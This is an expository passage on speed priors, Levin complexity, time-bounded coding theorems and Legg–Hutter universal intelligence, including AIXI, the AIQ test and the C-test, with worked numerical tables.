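Replacing K with a speed prior means summing over all programs instead of using only the shortest, and also penalizing running time, which K ignores. The table separates these two changes, using S_Kt as the speed prior, and gives the relative weights of A and B in each case.

| | Time is free | Time is charged |
|---|---|---|
| **Best single program** | Kolmogorov complexity, K: A is 2 times heavier | Levin complexity, Kt: B is 256 times heavier |
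| **Sum over all programs** | Solomonoff probability: B is 1.5 times heavier | Speed prior, S_Kt: B is 768 times heavier |

The figure of 256 is the ratio of 2^−6 to 2^−14. Summing over B's three programs triples B's relative weight in either column, raising 256 to 768, and penalizing running time multiplies that weight by 512 in either row. Schmidhuber's original prior makes B only 384 times heavier, because it penalizes length a second time and B's programs are longer.

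The coding theorem links prefix Kolmogorov complexity to algorithmic probability for finite strings, but its proof doesn't carry over directly to Levin complexity and the speed prior, which take the decoder's running time into account.

### How well speed priors predict

A speed prior gives every infinite sequence a probability of zero. Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so under S_Kt the first n bits of any sequence have a probability of at most 1/n. Learning is still possible because the number of mistakes depends on how quickly this probability falls, and it can fall slowly enough.

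Suppose a 100-bit program prints a sequence and takes n² steps to produce the first n bits. Filan and colleagues use a bound under which a predictor that always picks the likelier next bit makes at most −2 ln S(x) errors, where S is the predictor's prior, x is the part of the sequence seen so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. For S_Kt, the bound is about 194 errors in the first million bits and about 222 in the first billion. For Solomonoff's prior, it is about 139 errors however long the sequence runs. Penalizing running time replaces a fixed bound on errors with one that grows like log n, provided that the running time is at most some fixed power of n.

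The guarantee for S_Kt also covers random data, as long as a polynomial-time program can compute the probabilities to within a constant factor. If L is the expected loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, the extra loss from using S_Kt is at most

2D + 2√(L × D), where D grows no faster than log n

If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, even the best predictor is wrong on about 40 per cent of tosses. Over n tosses, a predictor based on S_Kt makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than the best predictor, and these extra errors as a share of all tosses approach zero as n grows.

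Filan and colleagues could prove the logarithmic bound for S_Fast only for deterministic sequences. A program that prints n fair coin tosses needs about n bits to specify them. S_Fast counts the program's length twice, so it gives the sequence a weight of roughly 2^−2n instead of 2^−n. The bound on errors then grows in proportion to n, which makes it too weak to be useful. They suspected that S_Fast fails to match the guarantee on random data, but left the question open. Schmidhuber's earlier guarantee, described in *The New AI*, covered only data drawn from a distribution that the speed prior dominates.

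S_Fast is faster to compute. The table gives the upper bounds that Filan and colleagues proved on the time needed to approximate each prior with any fixed relative accuracy.

| | S_Fast | S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of n bits | exponential in n | doubly exponential in n |
| First n bits of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial in n | exponential in a power of n |

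The difference comes from long programs that finish quickly. After k phases of FAST, the programs still missing can add at most 2^−k to S_Fast, so one more phase halves the possible error. For S_Kt, the missing programs can add as much as about 2/k, because there may be 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits that each finish in k + 1 steps. Halving the possible error then requires doubling the number of phases, and each phase takes twice as long as the last.

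Neither prior can be approximated in polynomial time for every string. If a fast approximation existed, a program could use it to build a sequence by always printing the bit that is less likely under the prior. That sequence would be computable in polynomial time, so the prior should make only logarithmically many errors when predicting it. This is a contradiction, because the sequence is constructed to make every prediction wrong.

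Fast predictors with narrower guarantees are still possible. Filan and colleagues describe Vladimir Vovk's 1989 predictor, which runs in polynomial time. Its user has to fix a time limit in advance, and its guarantee doesn't cover data that need more time. S_Kt covers every polynomial time limit, but no polynomial-time program can compute it.

Kt is computable, unlike K. Every string has a program that prints it, which limits how many phases one has to run. Its computability has made Kt attractive for intelligence tests. Computing it may still be slow. *The program is still there* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Brandt that no algorithm can decide in linear time whether a string's Kt is below a given number.

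### A lawful universe with a long running time

The hardest case for these measures is a universe that has simple laws but takes an extremely long time to compute. Suppose a 1,000-bit program contains the laws of physics, the initial conditions and instructions for picking out what one observer sees, and that it runs for 2^400 steps, or about 10^120. Its length plus the logarithm of its running time is 1,400 bits. If the observer has seen a billion bits of data, the total for a program that just lists them is about a billion bits. The physics program is still far simpler by this measure, because its long running time adds only 400 bits.

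A lawful program that needs less computation is a more serious rival. For example, such a program might be 1,200 bits long, compute only what the observer sees, approximate everything else and finish in 2^100 steps.

| | Whole universe | Observer only | Which is heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 1,000 bits | 1,200 bits | whole universe, by 2^200 |
| Length plus log time, as in S_Kt | 1,400 bits | 1,300 bits | observer only, by 2^100 |
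| Twice the length plus log time, as in S_Fast | 2,400 bits | 2,500 bits | whole universe, by 2^100 |

The two speed priors therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the observer should believe in the rest of the universe. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the size of the penalty for computation time, relative to the penalty for program length, matters as much as the decision to penalize time. Some AI safety researchers think the same preference for hypotheses that need little computation could help exclude deceptive ones.

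Our universe also seems to take a very long time to simulate. Every known general method for simulating a large quantum system on an ordinary computer has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of particles. If simulating 3,000 particles took 2^3000 steps, the time term in Levin complexity would be 3,000 bits, three times the length of the program in the example. The time term could be far smaller on a quantum computer.

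In December 2000, a correspondent on an internet mailing list argued to Schmidhuber that the speed prior depends heavily on the reference machine, since a quantum computer produces some strings much faster than a classical one. The correspondent also imagined a computer that duplicates itself whenever it reads a bit, to follow both possibilities at once. A speed prior built on that machine would still satisfy Schmidhuber's postulate but would no longer imply that apparent randomness has a hidden cause.

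Schmidhuber replied that his paper assumes no machines beyond ordinary ones, and that quantum physics doesn't require any. He added that endless duplication leads to uncountable sets, which make an explanation needlessly complicated. This is a reasonable answer to the self-duplicating computer but a weaker one to the quantum computer. An ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, but the dispute is about how long the calculation takes, since the prior penalizes running time.

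More broadly, he argues that the universe takes less computation than it appears to. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* he predicts that the timing of radioactive beta decay, which physicists regard as random, comes from a short and fast pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. He also predicts that the chance of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^−n, unless its early history was unusually hard to compute. In the later lecture he adds that quantum computers large enough to break cryptographic codes will not work well, because they would need too many computational resources. He concedes that the prediction about the universe's duration can't be verified, but a quantum computer that broke such codes would count against his prediction about those machines.

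Schmidhuber argues that we should expect our universe to be quick to compute, because something with limited resources may be computing it. A programmer who wanted to run every possible universe would do best to use FAST, which computes each one as quickly as its fastest program does, up to a constant factor. Observers should then expect to find themselves in a history that FAST reaches early. Schmidhuber considers limited resources a rather weak assumption, but his argument depends on it, because running time uses up resources only if something is computing the universe.

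### Charging by the gate

Another way to penalize computation is to measure circuits instead of programs. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) defines the complexity of a string as the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that outputs any bit of the string when given that bit's position. A circuit has no loops, so it always finishes, in time proportional to its number of gates. The definition requires choosing a gate, but not a reference machine.

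Wyeth and Sturtivant's prior sums over all circuits that produce a string, giving larger circuits less weight. They also study a simpler predictor that uses only the smallest circuit consistent with the bits seen so far. Except when equally small circuits disagree about the next bit, each error means the smallest consistent circuit has to grow by at least one gate. If a 50-gate circuit produces the whole string, the predictor therefore makes at most 50 errors outside those ties. The theory covers strings of a fixed length, and they leave infinite sequences to future work.

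Counting gates penalizes long computations much more heavily than Kt does, because Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time. For a program that runs for a million steps, Kt adds about 20 bits, but writing the computation as a circuit may take a million gates or more. The universe that runs for 2^400 steps would need at least 2^400 gates if no shortcut existed. Listing the observer's billion bits takes far fewer. Wyeth and Sturtivant show that a circuit can store a single bit of an n-bit string with at most 2 log n gates, which is about 60 gates per bit here, or 60 billion in all. A predictor that picks the smallest circuit would therefore never choose the one that computes the whole universe.

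## The coding theorem under time limits

When running time is unlimited, the coding theorem implies that a finite string has nearly the same complexity whether we count only the shortest program that produces it or all the programs that do. A time-limited version would guarantee that if a fast random process produces a string with probability δ, then some fast program of about log(1/δ) bits also produces it.

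Researchers have proved time-bounded coding theorems for programs that can toss coins. For deterministic programs, proving even a very weak version would settle the open question of whether fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem solvable in exponential time.

The random process in these theorems is a sampler, a randomized program that takes a length n and prints an n-bit string in time polynomial in n. As a running example, suppose a sampler tosses 10,000 coins and prints a particular 1,000-bit string x with probability 2^−100.

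### Short codewords that take too long to decode

The usual proof gives x a codeword of about 100 bits, but to find the string it encodes, the decoder has to repeat the whole enumeration, running the sampler on all 2^10,000 sequences of coin tosses. The logarithm of that time adds 10,000 bits to Kt, so a program that lists the 1,000 bits of x gives a much smaller total. Storing one sequence of tosses that leads to x makes decoding fast, but takes 10,000 bits.

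The difficulty disappears if a program can quickly compute the total probability of all strings that come before x in alphabetical order. Each string occupies an interval between 0 and 1 whose width is its probability. About 100 bits are enough to name a point inside x's interval, and a decoder can find the string there by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) explain in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that Claude Shannon's 1948 code also uses cumulative probabilities. But for many samplers that are easy to run, nobody knows a fast way to compute the probabilities of their outputs.

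### Descriptions that use randomness

Two measures allow randomness in the description of a string:

- **rKt(x)** is the minimum of program length plus log running time, over randomized programs that print x with probability at least 2/3.
- **pK^t(x)** is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all random strings w, some k-bit program that can read w prints x within t steps.

For rKt, a single program must work for most strings w of coin tosses, whereas for pK^t the program can differ for each w, as if a sender and a receiver could both see w before the sender chose a message. In pK^t, the time limit t is fixed in advance, and neither t nor the length of w counts toward the complexity.

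Prime numbers are an example of how much randomness can help. The best general bound on the Kt of some n-bit prime was about n/2, but Lu and Oliveira report in their 2022 survey that for every ε > 0, infinitely many primes have an rKt of at most n^ε, where n is the prime's length in bits. The proof uses a randomized procedure that, given the right short seed, prints the same prime on most runs. Testing random numbers until one is prime would not prove the result, because it gives a different prime each time.

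### Where the factor of two comes from

Lu and Oliveira (2021), in *An Efficient Coding Theorem*, proved that rKt(x) is at most a constant multiple of log(1/δ), plus a term of order log n. Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022), in *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, reduced the constant to 2:

rKt(x) ≤ 2 log(1/δ) + O(log n + (log log(1/δ))²)

For the running example, the method works as follows:

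1. The encoder computes a fingerprint of x, a string of about 100 bits.
2. The decoder runs the sampler a few times 2^100 times and lists the results. The list very probably contains x.
3. The decoder finds the string on the list that matches the fingerprint.

The fingerprint accounts for 100 bits, and the logarithm of the decoder's running time for another 100.

The fingerprint is the hard part because the encoder doesn't know which other strings will be on the decoder's list. A simple fingerprint is a random prime number and the remainder when x is divided by it. The prime and the remainder each need about 100 bits to distinguish x from 2^100 other strings, which raises the total to about 300 bits.

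Lu and colleagues instead give every string a set of possible fingerprints. They choose the sets so that, for any list of the right size, the decoder can reserve nearly all of each string's fingerprints for that string alone. To encode a string x, the encoder picks one of x's fingerprints at random, and this fingerprint is very likely to be reserved for x. The decoder must also reserve fingerprints quickly, because if its running time grew with the square of the list's length, the time term would double to 200 bits.

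The encoder never runs the sampler, so it works in polynomial time however slow the sampler is. The 2021 paper uses this to compress strings without information about their source. If x has rKt k, a sampler that picks a random k-bit program and runs it for 2^k steps prints x with a probability of about 2^−k. Since k is unknown, the encoder computes a fingerprint for each of a range of guesses. This gives at most log n descriptions, or about ten for a 1,000-bit string. With high probability, at least one of them is within a constant factor of the best possible, although checking which of them work may take exponential time.

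### Whether the factor can be improved

Lu and colleagues also proved that 2 is the best possible factor for any theorem with a fast encoder, provided that certain pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that algorithms with limited time can't distinguish from a random one. An attacker can break a generator with an ℓ-bit seed in about 2^ℓ steps by trying every seed. The assumption, which they call Crypto-SETH, is that for every γ below 1, some generator withstands all attacks that take up to 2^(γℓ) steps.

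Suppose such a generator turns 100-bit seeds into 200-bit strings, all different. A sampler that picks a seed at random prints each of these strings with probability 2^−100. Suppose also that a fast encoder could describe each string with an rKt of 150 instead of 200. There are 2^100 strings, so a typical description needs about 100 bits. That leaves 50 for the logarithm of the running time, so decoding takes at most about 2^50 steps.

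An attacker could then take any 200-bit string, encode it, run the decoder for 2^50 steps and check whether the same string comes back. It often would for the generator's outputs but almost never for truly random strings, because very few of those have descriptions of 150 bits or fewer. The attack would take about 2^50 steps to break a generator that was supposed to withstand attacks of nearly 2^100 steps.

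Crypto-SETH is named after the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the time needed to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, and therefore SETH, as Lance Fortnow explained that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The logic problem 3-SAT with N variables can be solved in 2^o(N) steps, where o(N) grows more slowly than N.

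This does not refute Crypto-SETH. An attacker can express the search for a seed as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs roughly one variable for every logic gate in the generator's computation, rather than one for every bit of the seed. Suppose a generator with a 100-bit seed uses 10,000 gates. Even an algorithm that solved 3-SAT with N variables in 2^(N/20) steps would take 2^500 steps, while trying every seed takes 2^100. The refutation does rule out generators whose number of gates grows only in proportion to seed length. But Crypto-SETH allows generators any polynomial running time, so slower ones are still candidates.

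The refutation does weaken the case for the assumption, which rested partly on an analogy with a hypothesis that turned out to be false. Lu and colleagues had already noted that Crypto-SETH fails against attackers who can prepare unlimited advice for each length, so they restricted it to attackers without such advice.

The limit applies only to theorems with a fast encoder. A description with an rKt of about 100 may still exist, even if nobody can find it quickly. Lu and colleagues show that it does exist under a different assumption. They assume that some problem that randomized algorithms can solve in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits may guess. Circuits that may guess can already solve 3-SAT easily, so the new algorithm gives them no obvious advantage. Proving the same bound without an assumption is an open problem.

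### Sharing the random string

The factor of 2 disappears for pK^t. Suppose the shared string w lists several times 2^100 random sequences of coin tosses. Very probably, at least one of them makes the sampler print x, and its position in the list takes slightly more than 100 bits to write down. The decoder looks up that sequence and runs the sampler on it once.

A list of that length would take far too long to read. In the actual proof, w is much shorter and defines a function that quickly computes any sequence on the list from its position. If the sampler runs in time T, and t is a suitable polynomial in T, the result is

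pK^t(x) ≤ log(1/δ) + O(log T)

This theorem needs no unproved assumption. But the 100-bit position is useless without w, and a different w would give a different position, so a low pK^t doesn't mean that x has a single short program.

The measure rK^t fixes the time limit and requires one randomized program for x. Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima point out in *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) that for polynomial time limits, the optimal bound was known only for distributions whose cumulative probabilities are easy to compute. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still knew of no such theorem for all fast samplers.

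### What a theorem for deterministic programs would imply

Antunes and Fortnow proved in 2009 that Kt(x) is at most log(1/δ) + O(log n) if some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits can query a powerful oracle. Such a problem would let us build a pseudorandom generator whose output can replace w. The generator's seed has only about log n bits, so a deterministic program can store it along with the position.

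Nobody has proved this bound without an assumption, and Hu, Lu and Oliveira (2026), in *Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds*, explain why it is so hard. They consider a much weaker bound:

Kt(x) ≤ (n/δ)^ε, for every ε > 0 and infinitely many lengths n

This grows with a power of 1/δ instead of its logarithm, so it is useful only for fairly probable strings. Yet Hu and colleagues proved that it holds for all fast samplers if and only if EXP ≠ BPP. EXP is the class of problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in exponential time, and BPP is the class that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Complexity theorists expect these classes to differ but have not proved it.

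An even weaker statement is equivalent. Suppose a sampler prints the same n-bit string almost every time. Showing that, for infinitely many n, the Kt of such a string is below n by more than any fixed multiple of log n would be enough to prove EXP ≠ BPP.

To see why, take any yes-or-no problem that a randomized algorithm can solve in exponential time. The algorithm can print its answers to all 2^n questions of length n as a table of 2^n bits. Repeating each calculation makes errors rare, so the algorithm is a sampler that prints the same table almost every time. The modest statement then implies that infinitely many of these tables have Kt noticeably below their length.

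But for every n, a search through all programs can find a table with no such saving, in time doubly exponential in n. These tables define a problem that can be solved in doubly exponential time but not in randomized exponential time. No such problem could exist if EXP equalled BPP.

In the other direction, if EXP ≠ BPP, then a generator can stretch n^ε random bits into coin tosses good enough for the sampler. If x has a high enough probability, some seed makes the sampler print x, and a program can store that seed. Running the generator takes about 2^(n^ε) steps, which adds only about n^ε bits to Kt.

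A bound proportional to log(1/δ), like the one for rKt, would prove the stronger result that, for every constant c, deterministic algorithms can solve some problem in exponential time that randomized algorithms cannot solve in 2^(cn) steps.

Hu and colleagues also studied randomized programs that print either x or a failure symbol, and never a wrong string. When a sampler gives the same probability to all its possible outputs, the known method for rKt yields such programs. Extending this to every fast sampler would, as before, separate two complexity classes that nobody has yet separated. Requiring that a program never print a wrong string is therefore an obstacle even when the program can use randomness.

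### One string under each theorem

The table gives the guarantees for the 1,000-bit string x, which the sampler prints with probability 2^−100. It leaves out smaller terms, such as the length of the sampler's code.

| Measure | Guaranteed size | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| K | 100 bits | none, but decoding time is unlimited |
| pK^t | 100 bits | encoder and decoder share a random string |
| rKt, with prime-number fingerprints | 300 bits | none |
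| rKt, with the improved fingerprints | 200 bits | none |
| rKt, without a fast encoder | 100 bits | unproved assumption about circuits |
| Kt | 100 bits | stronger unproved assumption about circuits |
| Kt | 1,000 bits | none; the program lists x |

The smaller terms can matter at this scale. For the improved fingerprints, they include (log log(1/δ))², about 44 here, times an unspecified constant. The theorems are more informative for much longer strings with much smaller probabilities.

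### Two choices that no longer coincide

These results also bear on whether Kt and the speed prior S_Kt stay close. A fast sampler for x gives many programs for x, one for each sequence of coin tosses that produces it. Together, they give x a weight under S_Kt of at least δ divided by some power of n. If Kt(x) never exceeded a constant multiple of −log S_Kt(x), a coding theorem for Kt with a bound proportional to log(1/δ) would follow. Proving that the two measures always stay this close would therefore also prove that EXP ≠ BPP.

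With a fixed time limit, pK^t is a close counterpart to the sum over programs. Goldberg and colleagues define q^t(x) as minus the logarithm of the probability that a universal machine prints x within t steps on random input. The coding theorem for pK^t shows that pK^t, with a polynomially larger time limit, exceeds q^t by at most a term of order log t. No unconditional theorem gives the same bound for the shortest deterministic program.

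Sums over programs also keep the product rule of probability, whose counterpart for shortest programs can fail under time limits. Under any probability distribution, the probability of a pair is the probability of the first item times that of the second given the first. The counterpart for K, called symmetry of information, is that the complexity of a pair equals the complexity of the first string plus that of the second given the first, up to logarithmic terms. Goldberg and colleagues note that the time-bounded versions of this rule do not hold in general. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) describes an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine that every program can call, with which the rule for rKt fails by an amount proportional to the length of the strings. Any proof of the rule for rKt would therefore have to use methods that fail when programs can call such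 a subroutine.

The gap between the two choices may be small, because under the assumption of Antunes and Fortnow, a single deterministic program for x has nearly the same weight as the sum over all programs, up to a power of n. Without that assumption, the weight of x in the example could be about 2^−100 if all programs count, while the best guarantee for a single deterministic program is about 2^−1,000. A definition of intelligence that penalizes running time must therefore specify whether it weights an environment by its best program or by all of them and, if only the best one counts, whether that program may use randomness.

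## Intelligence as a weighted score over environments

Legg–Hutter intelligence weights environments by their complexity, so changing the complexity measure directly changes the score. *Universal Intelligence* derives the score from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and uses the weights to make "a wide range" precise.

### The score, term by term

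The intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ in E

E is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward π collects in μ over unlimited time. The weights add up to at most 1 and no V exceeds 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

Without the bound on total reward, an agent that earned 0.9 in every cycle and one that earned 0.5 would both collect infinite reward. The usual solution is to shrink future rewards by a fixed factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, an agent hardly plans beyond about 20 cycles. Legg and Hutter rejected this approach because any fixed planning horizon is too short for some tasks, and because they wanted a single definition without an adjustable parameter. Under the bound, each environment has its own schedule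 of rewards.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the reward in cycle k is 2^−k if the agent's action differs from its previous action, and 0 otherwise. An agent that bases its choices only on the latest observation cannot learn to alternate, but one that remembers the last two cycles can. The second agent can also exploit every regularity that the first can, so Legg and Hutter expect it to have a higher Υ overall. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, since it can only play chess, which is a single environment with a small weight.

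### AIXI as the highest scorer

An agent's Υ is proportional to its expected reward in an environment drawn at random, where each environment's probability is proportional to its weight. AIXI is the policy that maximizes this expected reward, so it has the highest Υ.

At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that fit its history, weighted by their prior probability and by how well they predicted what happened. It then looks ahead through the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is incomputable, but Leike and Hutter point out that computable policies can get arbitrarily close to its score. If later rewards count for less and less, a policy can follow a stored table of AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period and do anything afterwards.

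AIXI is the best policy only for the weights used to define it. Weights of 2^−K and weights from counting all programs give mixtures that agree only up to a constant factor, so the two versions of AIXI may choose different actions.

### Charging environments for time

Legg and Hutter kept K in their definition but suggested Levin complexity or Schmidhuber's speed prior for a practical test, mainly because K is incomputable. They also found it intuitive to count running time as part of complexity, since we would not usually call a very short program simple if it takes an enormous time to run.

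Counting an environment's running time toward its complexity does not limit how long the agent may think. This is consistent with another passage, in which they call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", because that passage concerns the agent's own computation. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make us consider it more intelligent than the human.

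Counting running time, as Kt does, weakens the invariance theorem. Translating a program for another machine adds a fixed number of bits to its length, but it may also slow the program down. If the translated program takes twice as long, Kt rises by one further bit. If it takes the square of the original time, the time term doubles, which adds 400 bits for a program that originally ran for 2^400 steps. Kt is therefore invariant only between machines that can simulate each other in linear time, as Legg and Hutter note.

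Kt also needs adapting to environments, because an environment never finishes running. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, charge for the slowest response instead:

Kt^max(μ, n) = the minimum, over programs for μ, of program length plus the log of the longest response time in the first n cycles

The limit n is necessary because some environments take longer and longer to respond. If the reward in cycle i depends on whether i is prime, the response time grows without bound as i increases, and without the limit the complexity would too.

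### Three agents under four weights

Suppose A and B from the earlier example are environments, and each response takes 1,024 steps in A and 2 in B, their original running times. Agent 1 earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere. Agent 2 does the same in B. Agent 3 earns 0.7 in both.

| Weight | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−K | 0.0625 | 0.0313 | 0.0656 |
| Solomonoff probability | 0.0625 | 0.0938 | 0.1094 |
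| 2^−Kt | 0.00006 | 0.0156 | 0.0110 |
| Speed prior, S_Kt | 0.00006 | 0.0469 | 0.0329 |

Agent 1 ranks above agent 2 under K, but below it under the other three measures. Agent 3 ranks first when the measure ignores computation time, but falls behind agent 2 when the measure includes it. Including time makes A's weight so small that doing well in both environments scores barely higher than doing well in B alone. The definition is meant to capture breadth, but in this example including time favours agent 2, a specialist.

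The same numbers would also determine what AIXI does. Suppose its first action is an irreversible choice between two doors, where the left door leads to the reward in A and the right door leads to it in B. If nothing else affects the choice, an AIXI built on K goes left, as agent 1 does, while one built on any of the other three measures goes right, as agent 2 does.

### A test that samples programs

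*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) avoids computing K by drawing environment programs at random. Shorter programs are drawn more often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards over the sample already includes the weights. The resulting test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), counts every program for an environment, so it approximates a score weighted by Solomonoff probability.

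The reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol. In each cycle the program can read the agent's past actions, and it writes a reward, between −100 and 100, and an observation. One bit at the start of the program determines whether all rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

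The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, about one program in ten. This is a crude penalty on running time, since programs within the limit are not penalized at all. Environment A, at 1,024 steps, would never appear in the test, and agent 1 would score zero. In practice, raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores, so slow programs seem to have mattered little on this machine.

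Legg and Veness tested six agents, usually on 10,000 sampled programs. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. Random chooses its actions at random.
2. Freq usually takes the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation.
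4. Q(λ) is a more general form of Q-learning.
5. HLQ(λ) is a similar method that also adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

The agents ranked in the expected order. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower, but only MC-AIXI changed rank, because it learns slowly. More simulations per decision consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, while a longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8.

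The results were similar with 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, and when the reward and the observation swapped places on the tape. But these are small changes to one machine, which Legg and Veness call a single data point. They regard dependence on the reference machine as perhaps the most worrying problem with the definition.

Sampling programs takes much less computation than finding their complexities. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for an earlier test, the C-test, meant running more than two trillion programs. The drawback of sampling is that AIQ gives only the length of one program that computes an environment, not the environment's complexity.

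### Levin complexity as a scale of difficulty

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, in which test-takers give the next letter of a sequence. For example, a, d, g, j continues with m and has a Kt of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d continues with d and has a Kt of 14. A higher Kt makes an item harder, whereas in Legg–Hutter intelligence greater complexity makes an environment count for less. Kt suits measuring difficulty because the running time of universal search roughly doubles with each additional bit of Kt.

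The C-test includes a sequence only if no other pattern of similar complexity predicts a different continuation. This makes the answers less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe report that people's C-test scores correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. But later work showed that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe concluded that the C-test captures only part of intelligence. The test also involves no planning or exploration, because nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next.

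Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test was meant to fill this gap. It is interactive, adapts the environments to the examinee's level and can be stopped at any time, though its score is more accurate the longer it runs. It replaces K with Kt^max and limits rewards to between −1 and 1 instead of bounding their total. They object to bounding the total because environments with short programs then tend to give most of their reward early, which favours hasty agents. They also keep only environments in which a random agent's expected reward is zero and the agent can always still influence its future rewards.

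Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran related experiments in 2011, described by Legg and Veness. The researchers used small random environments with 3, 6 or 9 states instead of programs for a universal machine, and estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip. Humans did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments' random structure suits algorithms better than people. The results are therefore weak evidence of how humans would score under a universal weighting.

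*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revisits the C-test with a language model as the reference machine. Programs are hints in English, such as "the weekdays backwards, interleaved with the months". A hint counts as short if the model assigns it a high probability after reading the start of the sequence. Its running time is the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes before it gives the right continuation. The Kt values are upper bounds because they are calculated from the best hint found, and a better one might exist.

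Of 151 sequences, 51 passed every check with Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, as the reference machine. Twelve language models then tried to supply the next five terms of each sequence. Success rates tended to be lower for sequences with higher Kt, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The correlation was −0.78 for K, which omits the time term.

Counting time made almost no difference on these items because the hardest had a Kt of 380 bits, and even a million tokens of reasoning would add only 20 bits. K and Kt differ greatly for objects such as A, but a small model with a limited token budget cannot certify items of that kind.

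The choice of reference machine mattered more. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, only 32 items passed, and many had a higher Kt than with Qwen3-14B. Hernández-Orallo fitted a curve to each examinee's results, and one can use these curves to rank the twelve models by the difficulty at which their expected success falls to one third. Claude Fable 5.1 comes fifth with Qwen3-14B and third with Phi-4, a reference model from another family. A different set of items passed with each reference model, which may account for part of the change.

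### A few simple environments dominate the sum

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the roughly 16 environments with a K of 4 bits or less would carry about 95 per cent of the weight in Legg–Hutter intelligence. Nothing very interesting can happen in these environments, and many give the same reward whatever the agent does. A brilliant agent that handled trivial tasks badly would get a low score. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes the same criticism and suggests that a very intelligent agent might sometimes do worse than less intelligent ones.

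How much a few environments dominate the score depends on the machine. In AIQ, just under 40 per cent of the environments had programs of ten symbols or fewer, and a significant share had programs of 20 symbols or more. Legg and Veness found many environments incomprehensible once their programs reached 30 symbols. Some of these longer programs may have much shorter equivalents, but it seems unlikely that 16 environments dominated the test.

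In 2009, Bill Hibbard proposed counting only environments above some minimum complexity L. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that nobody knows how to choose L, that weak agents need simple environments to show any ability, and that complex environments take longer to give a reliable result.

They also mention weights that fall more slowly. Suppose the environments with a complexity of k bits together have weight 1/(k(k + 1)), so that the weights for all values of k sum to 1. Environments above 4 bits then get 20 per cent of the weight, and those above 100 bits get about 1 per cent. If the total for each k were 2^−k, these shares would be about 6 per cent and less than one part in 10^30. But no choice of weights removes the problem entirely, because any weights with a finite sum give nearly all of that sum to some finite set of environments.

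Changing how much weight simple environments get can change how agents rank. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe draw invented performance curves for four agents, and the one that comes second when simple environments dominate comes last when only very complex ones count. Still, performance in simple and complex environments is related, because complex environments often contain simple ones. For example, an environment might behave like one simple environment if the agent's first action is "left" and like another if it is "right". An agent that is good at simple patterns will also do well in that environment.

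Legg and Hutter illustrate their appeal to Occam's razor with a game. A questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?", and "yes" wins the note. After twelve rounds an intelligent player says "yes" again, even if a hidden rule makes that answer fatal in round 13. A player too dull to notice the pattern might survive by luck. If simple and complex rules had equal weight, there would be no basis for scoring the intelligent player higher. This supports giving simple environments more weight, however interesting or uninteresting they are, but not the particular rate at which 2^−K declines.

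### Rigging the reference machine

The indifference machine described earlier gave AIXI no reason to prefer any action. Leike and Hutter also show how to make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. They add an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture while the agent follows π, but gives no reward after the agent departs from it. If AIXI assigns this environment a probability of 99 per cent, the expected value of departing from π is at most 0.01, so AIXI follows π whenever it expects more than that from doing so. AIXI never learns that the penalty isn't real, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while it follows π. If π is bad enough, AIXI's Υ on the original machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

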